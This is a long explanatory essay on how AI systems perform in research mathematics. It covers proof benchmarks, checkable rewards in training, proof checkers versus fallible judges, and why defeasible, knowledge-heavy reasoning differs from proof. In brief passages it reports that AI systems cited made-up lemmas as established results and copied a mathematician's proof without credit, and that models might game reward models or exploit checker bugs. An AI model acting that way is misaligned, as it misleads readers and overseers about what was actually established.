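These scores are from First Proof (2026). Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the June scores as "six or seven" and "four to five", because some proofs had errors on the border between minor and major. OpenAI's model was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October. ProofCouncil is a harness, software that calls models many times to break up a problem and check the work. In October it combined GPT-6 Astra with models from Anthropic and Google. Astra alone cost about $5 per solved problem, while the two extra problems that ProofCouncil solved cost over $900 each.

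Only a few AI systems are ahead in mathematics. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the other October entrants did worse. MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved only four problems. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five, a prudent choice because the organisers had begun to deduct points for wrong answers. Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none.

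Three of the five systems could search the web, so it is unclear how much they looked up. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes another harness around GPT-6 Astra that had no web access and also solved nine. Its grading was weaker, though, because a language model compared the final statements with the published answers but did not review the proofs.

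People score ten out of ten on First Proof by construction, and those who solved the problems had picked them, worked in their own specialities and taken as long as they needed. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked contributors how long they had taken. A problem about an equation for randomly disturbed heat flow took three mathematicians four to five weeks, and one AI system solved it by a different route that impressed the referees. A geometry problem took Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no AI system made substantial progress on it. The time a problem takes people is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

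The October problems ranged from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics. Probably no living mathematician could solve nine of them in a day, and few could do so in a year. So for proofs of about this length, the best system is ahead of any individual and just behind a panel of specialists with months to work.

### Gowers on search and judgment

In May 2026 Tim Gowers reported that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced "a piece of PhD-level research in an hour or so". By August OpenAI had published ten results on long-standing problems. But in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued that models were not yet better than all people at all of mathematics. He reasoned that models work so much faster than people that, if they were also better at everything, they would be producing a flood of results, which he did not see.

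Eight weeks later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. That is a flood by any ordinary standard, so this argument is now much weaker. But the release doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, because OpenAI's system failed on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted.

Gowers also noticed that most of the famous AI results up to August were counterexamples, and asked whether models are especially good at finding them. But it is hard to define a counterexample. For instance, Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number *N* such that every odd number above *N* is the sum of three primes. That *N* is a counterexample to the claim that no such number exists, yet everyone calls the result a theorem.

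In 1981 Gluskin showed that two ways of measuring length in *n*-dimensional space can differ about as much as a known upper limit allows. Formally, there is a positive constant *c* such that for every *n* there are two *n*-dimensional normed spaces at a "distance" of at least *c* × *n*. This statement has nearly the same logical form as Vinogradov's theorem, but mathematicians call it an example. According to Gowers, this is because Gluskin's whole problem was to construct the two spaces, whereas *N* was an afterthought for Vinogradov.

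We also tend to call something a counterexample only if we had good reason to believe the claim it refutes. One of OpenAI's August results was the first "non-sofic" group, roughly a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Gowers would call it an example rather than a counterexample, since he doubts that many experts firmly believed every group was sofic. Ordinary proofs also often involve searching for objects, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work, so a talent for finding things would help with theorems too.

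Gowers's explanation is that models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work quickly, so they can try many fairly standard ideas until one succeeds. People can't try that many, so they develop what he calls a "nose" for the promising lines of attack and abandon the rest early.

This might matter because a machine's speed can make up for poor judgment on short proofs but not on long ones. Suppose, for illustration, that every step of a proof has ten possible continuations. A good mathematician can discard all but two, while a machine can't discard any but works a million times faster. For a six-step proof, the machine can try all million paths in the time the mathematician takes to try one of 64. For a 12-step proof, the mathematician has 4,096 paths to try, but the machine has a trillion, which take it as long as a million would take the mathematician.

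Gowers found some support for this in the reactions of experts, who were often amazed by an AI solution and then decided that its approach was not very novel. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it repeatedly reduced his question to a narrower one without getting closer to an answer. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* similarly sorted that summer's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which mathematicians had thought far out of reach. But Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

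Later proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture count against the idea that AI is good mainly at counterexamples, since both are claims that something holds in every case. Gowers had already said that models could prove such statements, though not at the level of their best counterexamples, and that qualification is now out of date.

Gowers's claim about the "nose" has held up better. Levent Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so a person ruled out the alternatives at the start of the search, when a wrong choice wastes the most work. Local smoothing is harder to reconcile with his claim, because the AI proof depended on a new auxiliary equation. Choosing such an equation looks like a sign of a good nose, though a very large search might also find one.

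Gowers said a result like mathematicians' 2016 solution to the cap-set problem would convince him. The problem concerns how many points one can choose in a certain finite space without three of them lying on a line. The method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and a flurry of further work followed as people learned what it could do. Mathematicians are still working out why the Riemann proof succeeds, so nobody can yet say whether it is that kind of result. Gowers thought models would probably catch up with humans quite soon.

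### Explaining a proof and giving credit

The October referees gave the systems much lower scores for exposition and attribution than for correctness. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's had adequate citations. ProofCouncil produced nine correct solutions, but about a third of all its solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

According to the June reports, AI solutions often treated the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Some cited papers that did not contain the result they were cited for. Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz, all by translating his published proof of a related theorem into the new setting. Several solutions reused his phrasing line by line, and even his labels, without citing the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues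 remark that a human submission of this kind would have counted as plagiarism.

Bad writing and citations did not lower the headline scores, because the organisers had told referees to ask for no more than minor revisions to any correct and comprehensible proof. The score of "seven out of ten" therefore measures little besides the ability to find proofs.

Proof checkers don't help with credit, because they don't record where an idea came from. Douglas and colleagues cited the missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof as one reason to withhold such material for a short, fixed period, so that it appears with an account of what it does and does not establish. The credit dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof concerned OpenAI rather than its model. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using,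 and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

A defender of the models could reply that clumsy writing is weak evidence of poor reasoning. Alpöge's own outline of the Riemann proof baffled an expert, but the proof was correct. Some of the weakness also seems to come from lack of effort rather than ability, since ProofCouncil relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra but cited the literature better than Astra did alone. Unfamiliar writing also isn't always bad. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results cited in AI proofs of Euclid's propositions with those cited in Heath's edition. The AI proofs were more likely to differ from Heath's for propositions with more complex proofs.

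The reply is right about finding proofs but less convincing about analysis in general. To explain an argument, a writer has to know which step a sceptical reader will doubt, so hurrying over that step is partly a failure of judgment. Bad exposition also makes errors harder to find. Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings in June was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Mathematicians could use Lean to check the Riemann proof, but a hospital board reading an analyst's report on its death rate has only the explanation to judge by.

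### Choosing problems and forming concepts

Abouzaid and colleagues consider good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proofs, but they have no concrete proposal for testing AI's ability to come up with them. To illustrate this ability, Williams gives an example of a poor question: a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, which is a real question but probably not an interesting one.

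The clearest evidence that AI can be better at proving statements than at working out what to prove comes from one small case. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) concerns maps that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Without AI, its author had found a lower bound early that year that was essential for guessing what the main theorem should say. In October, GPT-6 Astra found the key part of that theorem's proof. But when the author asked it for lower bounds in particular cases, it did not find the earlier one. It could prove that bound once it had the statement.

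A case from August suggests the opposite. Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it then, but produced a partial result about the zeta function that nobody had requested. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". So a model can have a new idea and recognise that a by-product is worth publishing, at least after people have given it an important problem to work on.

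People still choose most of the problems that AI systems work on. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Johnson in June that he tackles a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". Bubeck has little reason to understate what his employer's models can do, though they have improved a lot since. AI systems have also ranked what they take to be the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI claimed in its October release to have proofs for 90 of them. But ranking problems that mathematicians have already posed is easier than posing a good new one.

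These cases are too few to show that AI is worse than people at choosing problems or forming concepts. A larger test would be hard to design. Thirty referees can judge a proof in two days, but the value of a good definition or conjecture may become clear only after years, through the work it makes possible.

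## Why have mathematics and logic suited AI training so well?

AI is furthest ahead at finding proofs, the part of a mathematician's work that is easiest to check. A quick, reliable check can be used to reward every good attempt during training, and later to help the trained system pick one answer from hundreds of attempts. If AI leads because of features that mathematics and logic have but hospital inquiries lack, its lead is weaker evidence of broad analytic superiority than the same lead would be in a person, who can't practise on millions of problems.

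### How a checkable reward trains a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and it learns most of its facts this way. Later, they use reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards, which repeats a short cycle. The model writes several answers to one problem, and a program scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the better answers relative to the worse ones.

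One popular algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the others in its group. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's "advantage", which is in essence

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are then

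- for each right answer, (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for each wrong answer, (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Training makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

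Practice problems therefore have to be of about the right difficulty. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of eight attempts about 92% of the time. Problems that are too easy also waste effort. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which describes a system that writes Lean proofs, reports dropping any problem the model had already proved more than three times. The model received a reward of 1 if Lean verified its proof and −1 otherwise.

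*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains that training gives every word in an answer the same advantage. This is a crude way to assign credit. If the program checks only the final number, it rewards a lucky guess after bad reasoning as much as a sound solution. A proof checker is stricter, because it rejects a proof with one bad step.

The older alternative is to have people rate the answers, which *AGPO* (2026) calls subjective and costly. To save money, developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. The first model may then learn to write answers that the second one overrates. *Structure Over Scale* notes that rewards based on verified answers avoid this risk.

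It's less clear how much this training adds to what a model could already do. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that RL with checkable rewards may work more by activating abilities the model already had than by adding new knowledge. Those abilities would have come from general text, which is mildly encouraging for broader analytic skill, but only transfer experiments can show whether practice at mathematics brings them out in other fields. This kind of training would also be a poor way to supply missing background knowledge.

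### An unlimited supply of practice

Problems in mathematics and logic are self-contained, so a computer can generate them in bulk. To make a logic grid puzzle, a program can choose the answer first, by assigning people and pets to houses. It then writes clues that fit this arrangement and confirms that no other arrangement fits them. A program could also simulate a hospital whose death rate had risen for a known reason, but the simulation would include only the causes its programmer had thought of.

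Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which predates the systems behind this year's famous proofs, shows how developers can exploit this. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes three stages of training. AlphaProof first learned to predict code and mathematical text. It then learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Lean's Mathlib library. In the main stage, it tried to prove or disprove statements in Lean and learned from the results.

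Far too few problems existed in Lean for that last stage, so a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations were presumably wrong, but this hardly mattered, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can practice proving or disproving.

AlphaProof could also practise for a single problem by generating easier, more general or otherwise related versions of it and training on those. It solved 44% of past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, when given 12 hours to search on one of Google's AI chips. Practising on variants raised this to 58% but took 500 chip-days per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it tried, after two to three days of practice on each. A contestant has an hour and a half per problem, which is too short to solve thousands of similar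 ones first.

AI models can practice mathematics and logic without waiting for real-world results. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole 17-million-line proof in under 28 minutes. By contrast, it takes five years to find out whether a new treatment improves five-year survival, however much computing power a developer has. Developers can train models on old cases with known outcomes, but the number of such cases is limited and a model may have already read the outcomes.

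Formal proofs are also unusually clean training data because software has checked every line, whereas medical and legal texts contain many errors that nobody has marked. Mathlib, a library of formal proofs, now has nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI is also making it possible to produce such data with much less human work. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced that its AI had produced about as many lines for a theorem on sphere packing in 24 dimensions. A project launched in September aims to put all known mathematics into formal code.

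### Searching with a checker

A checker is just as useful after training. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of *N* attempts is correct. If every attempt at a problem has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%. A proof checker such as Lean lets the system discard the failures and submit an attempt that passes, so the system also succeeds about 95% of the time. A program that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can therefore still be an excellent theorem prover.

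In practice, attempts are not independent, because some problems are beyond a given model. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined how Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, performed on competition problems from the MATH dataset. On average, the model solved a problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them, but they solved only 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, so extra tries at those rarely helped.

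### Searching with a fallible judge

Now suppose there is no proof checker, only a judge who accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge could be an expert in a hurry or another AI model. Of 300 attempts with a 1% chance each, about 3 are right and 297 are wrong. On average the judge accepts 2.85 of the right ones and 29.7 of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

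2.85 ÷ (2.85 + 29.7) ≈ 8.8%.

More attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted (here 0.0095), and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all (0.1085). The chance of submitting a right answer is

(*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

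The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so success can never exceed *a* ÷ *s*.

| Attempts | Success with a perfect checker | Success with the fallible judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6.0% |
| 40 | 33% | 8.7% |
| 300 | 95% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 8.8% |

On an easier problem, where half of all attempts are right, about 90% of the answers this judge accepts will be right. On hard problems, right answers are so rare that even a modest rate of false acceptances makes most of the accepted answers wrong. For 95% of accepted answers to be right when only 1% of attempts are right, the judge could accept only about one in every 2,000 wrong answers.

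Judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, which limits the benefit of consulting several. If their mistakes were independent, accepting only the answers that three judges approved would raise the share of right answers from 8.8% to about 90%. But in Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were approved by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote can even lower the share of right answers, if it accepts a larger proportion of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Iyengar found this on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

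Another common method uses no judge and submits the model's most frequent answer. On MATH, the small Llama model eventually produced a right answer to 98% of the problems, but this method's accuracy levelled off at about 43% because the right answer was often not the most frequent one.

Computer programming falls in between, because developers can run a program on test cases but the tests may miss a bug. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models rewrite programs until they passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but were wrong. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts would still have done worse than a strong model with one. With a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

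*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) names three cases in which a check exists: code with a test suite, a proof with a proof assistant, and a numerical answer with a key. Most fields have no comparable check. Answer keys work for training and exams but don't exist for unsolved problems, whereas a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before.

If the 300 attempts were explanations for a rise in deaths at a hospital, the judge would pass on about 33 to investigators, and three of those would be right. Investigators who checked them in random order would reach the first right one at about the eighth or ninth. At a week each, that would take two months, and the investigators would still have to recognise the right explanation when they reached it. When checking is this slow, an AI system can't make up for its mistakes by making many attempts, and has to beat people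 with one of its first few answers.

### A language model working with Lean

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, runs Gemini, a general language model, in a loop with Lean. A user supplies a theorem in Lean with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, where the proof should be. Gemini reasons about the problem in ordinary language, writes part of a proof and submits it to Lean. If the code fails, Gemini uses Lean's error message to revise it. The loop ends when Lean accepts a proof with no "sorry" in it, or when the budget runs out. A fuller version can also hand gaps in a proof to AlphaProof.

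Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, illustrate this with an Erdős problem that had been open since 1996. It concerns the numbers written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and the numbers written that way in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The problem is whether, as you count higher, the share of whole numbers that are the sum of one number from each list always stays above some fixed positive level.

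Gemini guessed that it does not and broke the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the main one. Gemini then split that part into smaller claims, one about places where a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4 and another about gaps between the sums near those places. AlphaProof proved these too, which completed the proof.

The fuller version solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The simple loop of Gemini and Lean later solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones and the researchers didn't try it on the other 344. When they replaced Gemini with smaller models, the loop solved none. So a checker can make a capable model reliable, but it can't compensate for a model that almost never produces the right approach.

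When the system failed, it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. In other cases it relied on lemmas that it had made up but described as established results. Lean detects both because the placeholder for the missing proof is still there. In a legal memo, by contrast, an invented precedent looks like any other citation until somebody looks it up.

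Even here, the researchers had to rely on a fallible method to choose which unfinished proofs to develop. Lean only accepts or rejects, so it can't show which of two unfinished proofs is closer to success. The researchers used a cheaper Gemini model to rank the attempts by plausibility, clarity and novelty. Its mistakes wasted computing time but could not let a false proof through, because Lean still had to accept the final version.

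### What a proof checker cannot check

The twin-primes mistake, a valid proof of the wrong statement, also happens in real research. A wrong translation is harmless in a practice problem, but in research it means the system has answered a different question. In the Erdős problem above, AlphaProof Nexus first proved a statement that used a different meaning of "density" from the one intended. Mathematicians corrected the statement, and the system solved that version too.

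Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a small error can make a formal statement false. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a version that allows every natural number is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this in a two-line statement. But the company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

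OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume the main theorem had been checked.

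Proof checkers are software, so they can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a brief spike in flaws found in Lean's core and other checkers in 2026, when AI models had become good at finding them. In principle, a model rewarded for passing a flawed checker could learn to exploit the flaw instead of proving anything. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checkers on an inert copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

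Better software can reduce the risk from bugs, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question. This check is usually a small part of the work in mathematics, but it may be most of the work in a hospital inquiry, since a high death rate doesn't by itself mean that care is unsafe.

### Has progress been faster where answers are easy to check?

If checkable rewards matter this much, progress should have sped up once developers began using them heavily, and mainly in the fields that have them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the timing by fitting eight curves, ranging from a straight line to runaway growth, to four measures of AI ability. It judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months of results.

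Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: a general index of benchmark scores, an index of mathematics scores, and the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Overall, separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024, fit the three measures best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

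Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not offer a precise growth rate. The cause is also uncertain, because developers made three changes at about the same time and the data can't separate their effects. They began to use more RL, give models more computing time per question and have them write out their reasoning.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning tasks, without outside tools. A computer scores the results, so a checkable answer evidently doesn't guarantee faster progress. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such tasks. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

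The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have tried hardest to improve their models and computers can easily check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. None of its four measures covers work like diagnosis or legal judgment, so the study can't show whether progress there kept pace.

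## What does analysis that needs broad background knowledge demand that a proof does not?

Diagnosis and legal judgment differ from proof in how quickly someone can check the answer, and also in that new information can overturn sound reasoning. A doctor can reason faultlessly from everything in the notes and still have to withdraw the diagnosis after learning something new, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later. AI researchers have known since the 1950s that this kind of reasoning is hard to program, and some philosophers doubted that computers could do it at all. Most of their arguments predate language models, so they need testing against what the models now do.

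### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

Deductive logic is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows if you add more. Nothing you learn later will stop Euclid's conclusion about primes from following from his premises. But if you hear that Tweety is a bird, you will conclude that it can fly, and you will take that back when you learn that it is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls arguments like this "defeasible", meaning that they are rationally compelling but not deductively valid.

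Suppose a 24-year-old comes to a British clinic in January with a fever, a headache and aching muscles.

1. **Symptoms.** Flu is going round, so the doctor concludes that this is probably flu and recommends rest.
2. **Travel history.** The patient came back from Ghana 12 days ago. Malaria begins in much the same way and can kill within days, so the doctor withdraws the first conclusion and orders a blood test. The test finds no parasites, which makes flu the best explanation again.
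3. **Drug record.** The patient takes doxycycline for acne. Doxycycline also acts against malaria parasites and may have kept their numbers too low for the test to detect. The doctor stops treating malaria as unlikely and repeats the test over the next two days.

Everything the doctor believed about the evidence is still true. The patient did have a fever, flu was going round and the test did find nothing. What changed is how much these facts support. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which this happens. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, as a second test that found parasites would be. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence means what it usually means, as the drug record is for the negative test. (Doxycycline also makes it less likely that the patient caught malaria in the first place, so one line in the record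 pulls both ways.)

To turn this into deduction, the doctor would have to list every exception to the rule that anyone with these symptoms in flu season has flu. For example, the patient may have been somewhere with malaria, have meningitis, or have started a drug that causes fever. Nobody can finish the list, because it would have to include exceptions that no doctor has met or imagined. Lawyers have the same difficulty. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of special circumstances, and a judge knows only the facts that the two sides have presented.

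In science too, an answer can be wrong because of a faulty assumption that rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth by assuming that it had begun molten and working out how long it took to cool. He got 98 million years at first and later 20 to 40 million, but the modern figure is about 4.5 billion. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (2006) points out in *Draft Information in Artificial Intelligence* that the calculation was correct. Kelvin had assumed that the known sources of heat were the only ones, and nobody yet knew about radioactive decay. Geophysicists have since attributed more of the error to the slow churning of hot rock inside the Earth, which Kelvin's model also left out.

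McCarthy calls a situation "bounded" if someone has decided in advance which phenomena to take into account. Structured reasoning tasks are bounded. Kelvin treated the cooling Earth as bounded too, and nothing in his calculation could have shown him that it was not.

### Deciding what is relevant

If any new fact might overturn a conclusion, a reasoner needs a way to tell which facts to consider. AI researchers first met a narrow form of this problem. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by drawing inferences in a formal language. They found it awkward to state what an action leaves unchanged, and this difficulty became known as the frame problem.

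The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that has two rules:

- After you paint an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After you move an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither the painting rule nor the moving rule excludes a change of colour during the move. A programmer can add a rule that moving leaves colour unchanged and another that painting leaves position unchanged. But with *M* actions and *N* properties, this takes almost *M* × *N* extra rules, or nearly 200,000 for 200 actions and 1,000 properties.

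A better solution is to assume that everything stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. New evidence can overturn this assumption, since you might move the object into a pot of paint. Logicians therefore had to invent formal systems in which new premises can cancel old conclusions, and these systems have now more or less solved the technical problem.

Philosophers saw a bigger problem behind it: how to tell which beliefs to revise after an action without going through all of them. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard must update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the teapot or the room temperature. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot must also update its belief about where the spoon is. Telling it to check only the relevant beliefs doesn't help, because relevance depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if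 it is making tea, and that the shelf underneath is now exposed if it is cleaning. Rules for recognising the task would need further rules about which features of the situation to look at, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress.

Jerry Fodor took the argument furthest in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where he made two claims about how people decide what to believe. One is that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. For example, if a hospice closes ten miles from a hospital, people who would have died in the hospice die in the hospital instead, and the hospital's death rate rises even though its care has not got worse. An analyst who reads only the hospital's own files will miss the cause.

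Fodor also claims that the support for a hypothesis is "sensitive to properties of the entire belief system", such as how simple and plausible the hypothesis makes that system. Suppose a change in record-keeping and a collapse in care on every ward would explain the death figures equally well. The analyst will prefer the change in record-keeping because a simultaneous collapse on every ward fits badly with everything else people know about hospitals, though no single fact would justify that preference.

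Fodor concluded that these processes might be beyond any computational explanation. *Holism Without Tears* quotes what Fodor called a law: "the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it". Even if this is true, a machine could still do what nobody understands. The frame problem arises for programs that store beliefs as separate sentences and apply explicit rules about them. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, and no programmer has written rules of relevance for it. We therefore have to test whether it takes the hospice into account.

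### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi gave another reason for pessimism in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), arguing that people know more than they can tell. You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but you probably couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. If much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, the expert cannot simply dictate it to a programmer.

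In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense facts by hand in a logical language, for example that people stop buying things once they die. The project aimed to give the program enough knowledge that it could learn the rest by reading. A 2005 paper that Lenat co-wrote conceded that this original promise "has not yet been fulfilled". *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* notes that critics judged the results harshly given the huge resources involved. It adds that a machine also needs a way to apply its stored facts to real problems, which is where researchers ran into the frame problem.

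Experts can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words if somebody asks in the right way. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could spot life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers worked out which cues they were using by questioning them about particular incidents. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in nursing or medical publications, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The research led to a training programme for new nurses. Before this research, a machine that learned only from medical texts would have lacked some of these cues, and what it had read about adults could have misled it.

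Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Klein had studied its successes. They expected to disagree, but they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them, which usually means long practice with good feedback.

A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse may meet both conditions. A trader who senses that a share price will rise probably does not, because any public information that predicted the rise would already have affected the price. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing hands between patients, and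 so gave them the disease.

A 1992 review by James Shanteau examined which professions develop real expertise. Mathematicians, chess masters and livestock judges were on the favourable list, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts were on the unfavourable one. Physicians were on both because they are good at some parts of their work and poor at others.

Machines that learn from rewards need regularity and feedback too, so AI can usually learn in the fields where people learn most reliably. AI may also beat people in other fields, because experts who have had little useful feedback may be easy to outperform. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that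 the clinicians had.

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, evidently because it treated the same evidence the same way every time. So a machine can outperform an expert while using only a small part of the expert's knowledge.

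### What language models change

Lenat expected a program to need hand-written common sense before it could learn by reading. Language models learn by reading from the start, and they have picked up far more facts than Cyc's staff could have typed. McCarthy complained that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, covered diseases, symptoms and drugs but not earlier patients, so it couldn't be told that the last patient with the same symptoms had died. A user can give a language model that information in one sentence. The old argument that machines could never acquire enough background knowledge was wrong, at least for knowledge people have written down.

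But the doctor in the example had to do more than know that doxycycline acts on malaria parasites. The doctor also had to notice that this mattered for a blood test, although the record listed "acne", and to realise before opening the record that something might be missing. A model could be excellent at recalling the fact when asked and still fail to use it here.

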